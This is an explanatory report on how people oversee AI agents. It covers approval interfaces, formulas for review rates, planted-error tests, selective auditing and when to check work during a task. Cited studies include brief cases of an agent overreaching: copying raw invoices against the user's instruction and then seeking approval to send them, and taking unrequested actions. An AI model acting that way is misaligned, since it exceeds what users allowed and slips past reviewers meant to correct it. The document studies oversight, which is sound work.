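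*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of better evidence. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

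Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The last column, calculated from the approval rates, shows how much information a decision provides, on average, about whether the request was unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Bits per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 0.13 |
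| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 0.19 |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 0.24 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 0.30 |

The full log gave more information per review than the short description but less per minute, about 0.38 bits compared with 0.49. The organised version gave the most per review and per minute, at about 0.54 bits per minute. It linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that the file to be sent contained raw invoice rows. Reviewers made fewer unsafe approvals with the organised version than with the log, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 more. With either of these two versions, reviewers let through 7 of the 30 violations that depended on several linked steps.

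Reviewers can block less overreach when they see fewer prompts, if the prompts themselves are no better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond their requests. People who set rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for those who reviewed every action, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Most of their rules told the agent to ask for approval, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

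The two sides agree on much of the remedy. Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to submit related actions together and to ask only about decisions that need human judgment. They add measures that an interface can't provide, such as breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention.

The retailer could also use planted errors to measure how accurate its own reviewers are. Suppose a manager who knows the current policy slips 20 day-20 approvals into a month's reviews, without paying any customer, and the reviewers reject eight. Their detection rate is then probably between 22% and 61%. If they reject none of the 20, they are most likely still using the old policy sheet.

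## Choosing how much to review

Reviewing all 400 of the refund agent's daily decisions at $3 each would cost $1,200 a day. The agent's outdated return window leads to 20 wrong refunds a day, and if each loses $40, the error costs $800 a day. But with no reviews, the agent would keep using the outdated window until the monthly accounts arrive. The best review rate is somewhere in between, and the retailer can estimate it from four numbers.

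### The procedure

1. List the beliefs that matter, which are the ones behind frequent or expensive decisions.
2. Find out what feedback each belief gets when it is wrong, and how soon.
3. Estimate the detection delay and the repair latency.
4. Price the harm that the wrong belief does per day.
5. Set the review rate that minimises the combined cost of reviews and harm.
6. Plant known errors to test whether reviewers find them as fast as expected.
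7. Revise the rate when the agent, the policies or the reviewers change.

For the refund agent, the first two steps might produce this list:

| Belief | Evidence that it is wrong | When the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Customers have 30 days to return goods | A reviewer reverses a refund | Depends on the review rate |
| Sale items are not refundable | Customers complain | Usually the same day |
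| Returns go to the old warehouse | The courier sends parcels back | After about a week |
| The courier pays for damaged goods | The courier's monthly statement | After up to 30 days |

Only the first mistaken belief needs reviewers to correct it. Customers report the second on their own, and the retailer could learn of the last two sooner by asking the courier for daily reports. Routine review comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, so those need approval in advance.

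### Deriving the rate

Suppose faults (beliefs that have become wrong) arise f times a day on average, and each costs H dollars a day until somebody repairs it. A review costs c dollars, detection takes N reviewed decisions, and repair takes L days. At r reviews a day, detection takes N/r days, so the average daily cost is

c r + f H (N/r + L)

More reviews raise the first term and lower the second. The slope of the total is c − f H N / r², which is zero when

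r = √(f H N / c)

At this rate, the retailer spends as much on reviews as it loses to undetected faults. The harm during repair, f H L, does not affect the best rate.

This simple, illustrative model is unpublished, and no study has tested it on deployed agents. It resembles Duncan's 1956 model for factory control charts. According to *Economic Design of X̄ Control Chart Under Measurement Error*, Duncan's model also includes the costs of false alarms and of finding the causes of real ones. *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts* (Montgomery, Heikes and Mance, 1975) develops a version for pass-or-fail inspection that sets the sample size, alarm limit and sampling interval together.

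Suppose the refund agent develops one fault like the outdated window every 60 days. From the earlier calculations of detection delay, N is 236 reviews if reviewers only mark decisions right or wrong, and 20 if they explain which rule the agent broke.

| | Pass or fail, $3 | Explained, $3 | Explained, $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews needed for detection (N) | 236 | 20 | 20 |
| Best number of reviews per day | 32 | 9 | 7 |
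| Average detection delay | 7.3 days | 2.1 days | 3 days |
| Reviews plus harm before detection, per day | $194 | $57 | $80 |

A one-day repair adds about $13 a day in every case. Explained reviews are still the better choice at twice the price. The cost depends on the price of one detection, c × N, so pass-or-fail reviews at $3 become cheaper only if an explained review costs more than about $35.

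The retailer does not need precise estimates of f or H. A fourfold error in either would lead it to review at double or half the best rate, which raises the cost of reviews and undetected faults by only 25%. At its current 20 pass-or-fail reviews a day, the retailer pays $217 a day instead of $194.

It could save about as much with a more sensitive alarm. N is 236 when the alarm is set to allow one false alarm per 10,000 reviews. Allowing one per 1,000 lowers N to 177, the best rate to 28 reviews a day and the cost to $168 a day. A false alarm then comes about every 36 days. If each costs $200 to investigate, that adds $6 a day, for a total of $174.

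A retailer may also want to limit the damage from a single fault. If M is the most that one fault may cost, the rate must be at least

r ≥ H N / (M − H L)

With a limit of $4,000 and a one-day repair, this gives a minimum of 59 pass-or-fail reviews a day or 5 explained ones. The best rate for explained reviews, 9 a day, already meets the limit. With pass-or-fail reviews, the retailer has to increase the rate from 32 a day to 59, which costs an extra $36 a day.

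This limit holds only for the average fault. At five explained reviews a day, 36% of faults would go undetected for four days because the reviewers happened not to pick an affected request. To reduce that to 5%, the retailer needs about 15 reviews a day. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to set audit budgets. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

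### Where the formula fails

If reviewers miss three in five of the wrong refunds they check, it takes 50 explained reviews to reveal the fault instead of 20. The best review rate then rises from 9 to 15 a day, and the cost rises from $57 to $89. Because of fatigue, the number of reviews needed (N) grows with the daily rate (r), so each extra review helps less than the formula assumes. If every reviewer uses the old policy sheet, no number of reviews will reveal the fault.

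Increasing audits may also speed up detection less than the formula predicts. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) tested a procedure that collects cases, some of which are audited after a delay, until it can reach a conclusion. The procedure took 183 steps on average when about 10% of cases were audited, and 93 when about 33% were. If the number of steps were inversely proportional to the audit rate, it would have fallen to about 55.

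More reviews cannot make up for a slow repair. If the correction waits two weeks for a new version of the model, the harm during repair averages $187 a day, more than three times the combined cost of explained reviews and undetected faults. Each fault then costs at least $11,200, so no review rate can keep it under $4,000. Shortening the repair by one day saves an average of $13 a day. Doubling the explained reviews from 9 to 18 would shorten detection by about a day, but cost $27 a day.

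Small or gradual changes are especially hard to detect with pass-or-fail reviews. Suppose an outdated rule affects only 10 requests a day, so the error rate rises from 2% to 4.5% instead of 7%. Detecting the change then takes 780 reviews, even with an alarm designed for a change of that size. At 32 reviews a day, the agent makes about 240 wrong refunds before the alarm goes off, compared with about 150 for the larger fault, because the smaller fault goes unnoticed for more than three times as long.

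Explained reviews avoid this problem. If reviewers check 9 of 400 decisions, each wrong refund has the same small chance of being checked, and the agent makes about 44 wrong refunds on average before a reviewer checks one. This average is the same whether the wrong refunds accumulate in two days or over a month. The retailer can therefore set the rate for explained reviews without knowing how many requests a fault will affect.

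Copies of an agent that share a mistaken belief make the same mistakes. If 100 shops run the refund agent from the same stored memory, one outdated rule costs $80,000 a day. The best rate for pass-or-fail reviews grows with the square root of the number of shops, to a total of about 320 a day. That is about three per shop, or 0.8% of decisions, compared with 8% for a shop on its own. An operator that used the rate for one shop as the total for all 100 would do a tenth of the reviews it needed. Even if the rule were fixed in a day, it would cost $80,000, so the operator should try each change to the memory in a few shops first.

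The share of activity that people review is therefore a poor measure of whether they review enough. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that OpenAI escalated 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs for review, and that people at Anthropic review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. Judging whether those shares are enough requires knowing how often faults arise, how much harm they cause and how many the automatic monitors miss.

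If reviewers cannot see an error, N is infinite and the formula gives an infinite review rate. For example, reviewers who check only paid refunds will never find a wrong refusal. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. To find errors that reviewers cannot see, the retailer needs other evidence, such as a sample of refusals or a comparison with the policy database.

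### Which decisions to review

The formula assumes that reviewers pick decisions at random, but some decisions are worth checking for their own sake. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a review is worth its cost when

q < 1 − e − c/w

where q is the probability that the decision is right, e the probability that it is wrong after review, c the cost of the review and w the cost of a wrong decision. With a $3 review, a $40 refund and a 1% chance of error after review, the threshold is 91.5%. An ordinary refund decision is right 98% of the time, so a review saves at most 80 cents by correcting it. Random reviews have to earn the rest of their cost by revealing faults.

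That rule treats each error separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for errors that spread through later unreviewed actions. If an unreviewed action does $1 of harm on average and a review costs $3, reviewing nothing is cheapest as long as errors do not spread. If they spread enough to raise the average harm to $2.50 per action when there is no review, reviewing a third of the actions is cheapest.

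Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine targeted and random review. Their method audits every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, and spot-checks the rest at random. Each error it finds moves the threshold by

η × (1 − π − α) / π

where π is the probability that the method would audit that decision, α the share of errors that may escape and η a step size. Suppose α is 20%, the spot-check rate is 5% and η is 0.01. An error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 0.15, while one found below the threshold lowers it by 0.002. The spot-checked error has more influence because it stands for about 20 similar errors, most of which nobody checked.

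Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape review approaches α even if the confidence scores are misleading. The gap is at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where γ is the spot-check rate. With these settings, it takes 1,200 errors to guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points. The refund agent would need 43 days to make that many, even with the outdated window. The guarantee also assumes that auditors never miss an error.

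*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar combination for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. In one version, people reviewed only the cases an AI flagged. In the other, they also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review. When the AI detected fewer errors, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target with flagged-case review alone, and 25 met it with both kinds of review. Ordinary review could find some errors the AI had missed, but not errors a person had failed to correct in flagged cases.

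### Testing and revising the rate

A random sample of real decisions contains too few errors to measure how well reviewers catch them. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain only two defective items, so a single miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The remedy is to test reviewers on many more defective items and adjust for the true defect rate when estimating overall accuracy.

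The retailer can test detection delay in the same way. It picks a rule, pretends the rule has changed, and adds a realistic number of wrong decisions to the pool reviewers draw from. With nine explained reviews a day, about one in ten of these simulated faults should still be undetected after five days. If four in ten are still undetected, reviewers are probably missing errors and N is larger than the retailer assumed. The test should continue until the repair is in use, because a reviewer can reject a decision without the agent being corrected.

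The retailer should also update f. If faults turn out to be a quarter as frequent as expected, it can halve the review rate. *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986) used Duncan's model to link the best sampling interval to the current rate of disturbances, and proposed a procedure for switching between intervals. A period without detected faults may mean that faults are rarer or that reviewers missed them, and the planted errors help to distinguish the two.

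It takes many clean reviews to show that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a person who checks AI drafts. Looking for errors in a draft takes five minutes on average, correcting an error takes ten minutes, and leaving one in takes up ten hours later. Checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the person has to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

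In Lijo's model, too much trust loses more time than too little. Someone who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses up to 33.5 minutes per draft, while someone who believes it is ten times too high loses about 7. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on briefs with nine figures each. When told an error rate a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when told the true rate. The experiment used only one AI model, so people may react differently.

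Utah reduces review in stages for AI systems that handle prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must review the first 250 cases handled by Legion's AI, which renews psychiatric medication, before the prescriptions go out, and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, with a threshold of 99%, and then a random sample every month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports similar stages for Nolla Health's acne treatments, ending with weekly samples. With monthly samples, a new fault could go unnoticed for a month, however large each sample is.

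The first of Legion's thresholds allows four disagreements in 250 cases. If the reviewers were always right, an AI that was wrong 3% of the time would have a 13% chance of passing. Real reviewers make mistakes, which can also cause a good system to fail. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that another company's AI recommended. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had agreed with 97% of all the renewals. Both figures would fail Legion's standard, although part of the shortfall came from disagreement between physicians.

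### When to check within a single task

The question of how much to review also comes up within a single long task. If a person checks the agent's work only at the end, an early mistake can spoil every later step, but checking every step can take about as much work as doing the task themselves.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a trip. People usually checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

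Their model turns this pattern into expected time. If each step is right with probability p, the probability that the first error comes at step m after the last check is

p^(m−1) × (1 − p)

If the error is at step m and the next check comes after step j, the person inspects m steps to find the error and the agent redoes j − m + 1 steps. The model weights the time for each case by its probability, adds the time for the check, and works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time. The probabilities and times can differ from step to step.

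In one test task, an agent fills a shopping cart in eight steps of 20 seconds each, and each step is right 87.5% of the time. It completes the whole task correctly only 34% of the time. If it makes a mistake at step 2 and the person checks only at the end, the agent redoes seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. A check after step 4 reduces this to three steps, which take 60 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent at shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. With the model's checks, the average time fell by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. People spent more time on checks overall, but each check was 38% shorter because it covered fewer steps. The time spent redoing work fell by 22%.

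The benefit depended on where the error was:

| Position of the error | Change in total time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early | 29% less |
| Middle | 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Real errors may well come early, as they usually did in the failed runs Wang and colleagues studied. But each person supervised seven tasks, six of which contained an error, so the experiment provides little evidence about the drawbacks of extra checks when the agent makes no mistakes.

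The best number of checks falls quickly as agents improve. In a simulation with 16 steps, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step was right 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it kept only the check at the end. When reliability varied between steps, it placed more checks among the less reliable steps. Random checks at their best frequency took only slightly longer than the model's schedule, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right number of checks.

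In the model, the person can tell correct steps from faulty ones and never approves a faulty one. Yet in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight people, the person missed an error. A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and were more confident, but no more accurate. The model also counts only time, so Zhou and colleagues suggest that some high-stakes actions may need a mandatory check regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

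If a program or another model does the checking, the calculation is simpler. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider an agent that checks its work every k steps and returns to the last approved step if the check fails. The expected cost of n steps, measured in model calls, is

(n/k) × (k + v) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

where v is the cost of a check and ε the error rate per step. The best k is about √(v/ε) when errors are rare and checks are cheap. The refund formula has the same form, since the time between reviews, 1/r, is √(c / (f H N)).

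Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model made an error on 4.9% of steps and a check took 0.874 calls, so the rule gives an interval of about four steps between checks. By the formula, a chain should then take about 24 calls, compared with 32 when checking after every step and 38 when checking only at the end. On 100 new chains, checking every four steps took an average of 25.2 calls per chain and left one chain wrong. In a separate test without checks, 51 of 100 chains were correct. The check relied on a program that combined the steps in advance without adding to the call count, which few real tasks allow.

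Going back to a saved step works only if that step is free of the error. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem in scientific computing, where a system can keep only a few saved states. If an error stays hidden for longer than those states cover, all of them contain it, and the run is lost. Verifying each state before saving it removes that risk but requires extra checks.

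Restoring a language-model agent to a clean saved state may not be enough, because the agent can make the same mistake again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. The person who finds the error therefore also has to tell the agent what to change, as people did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.
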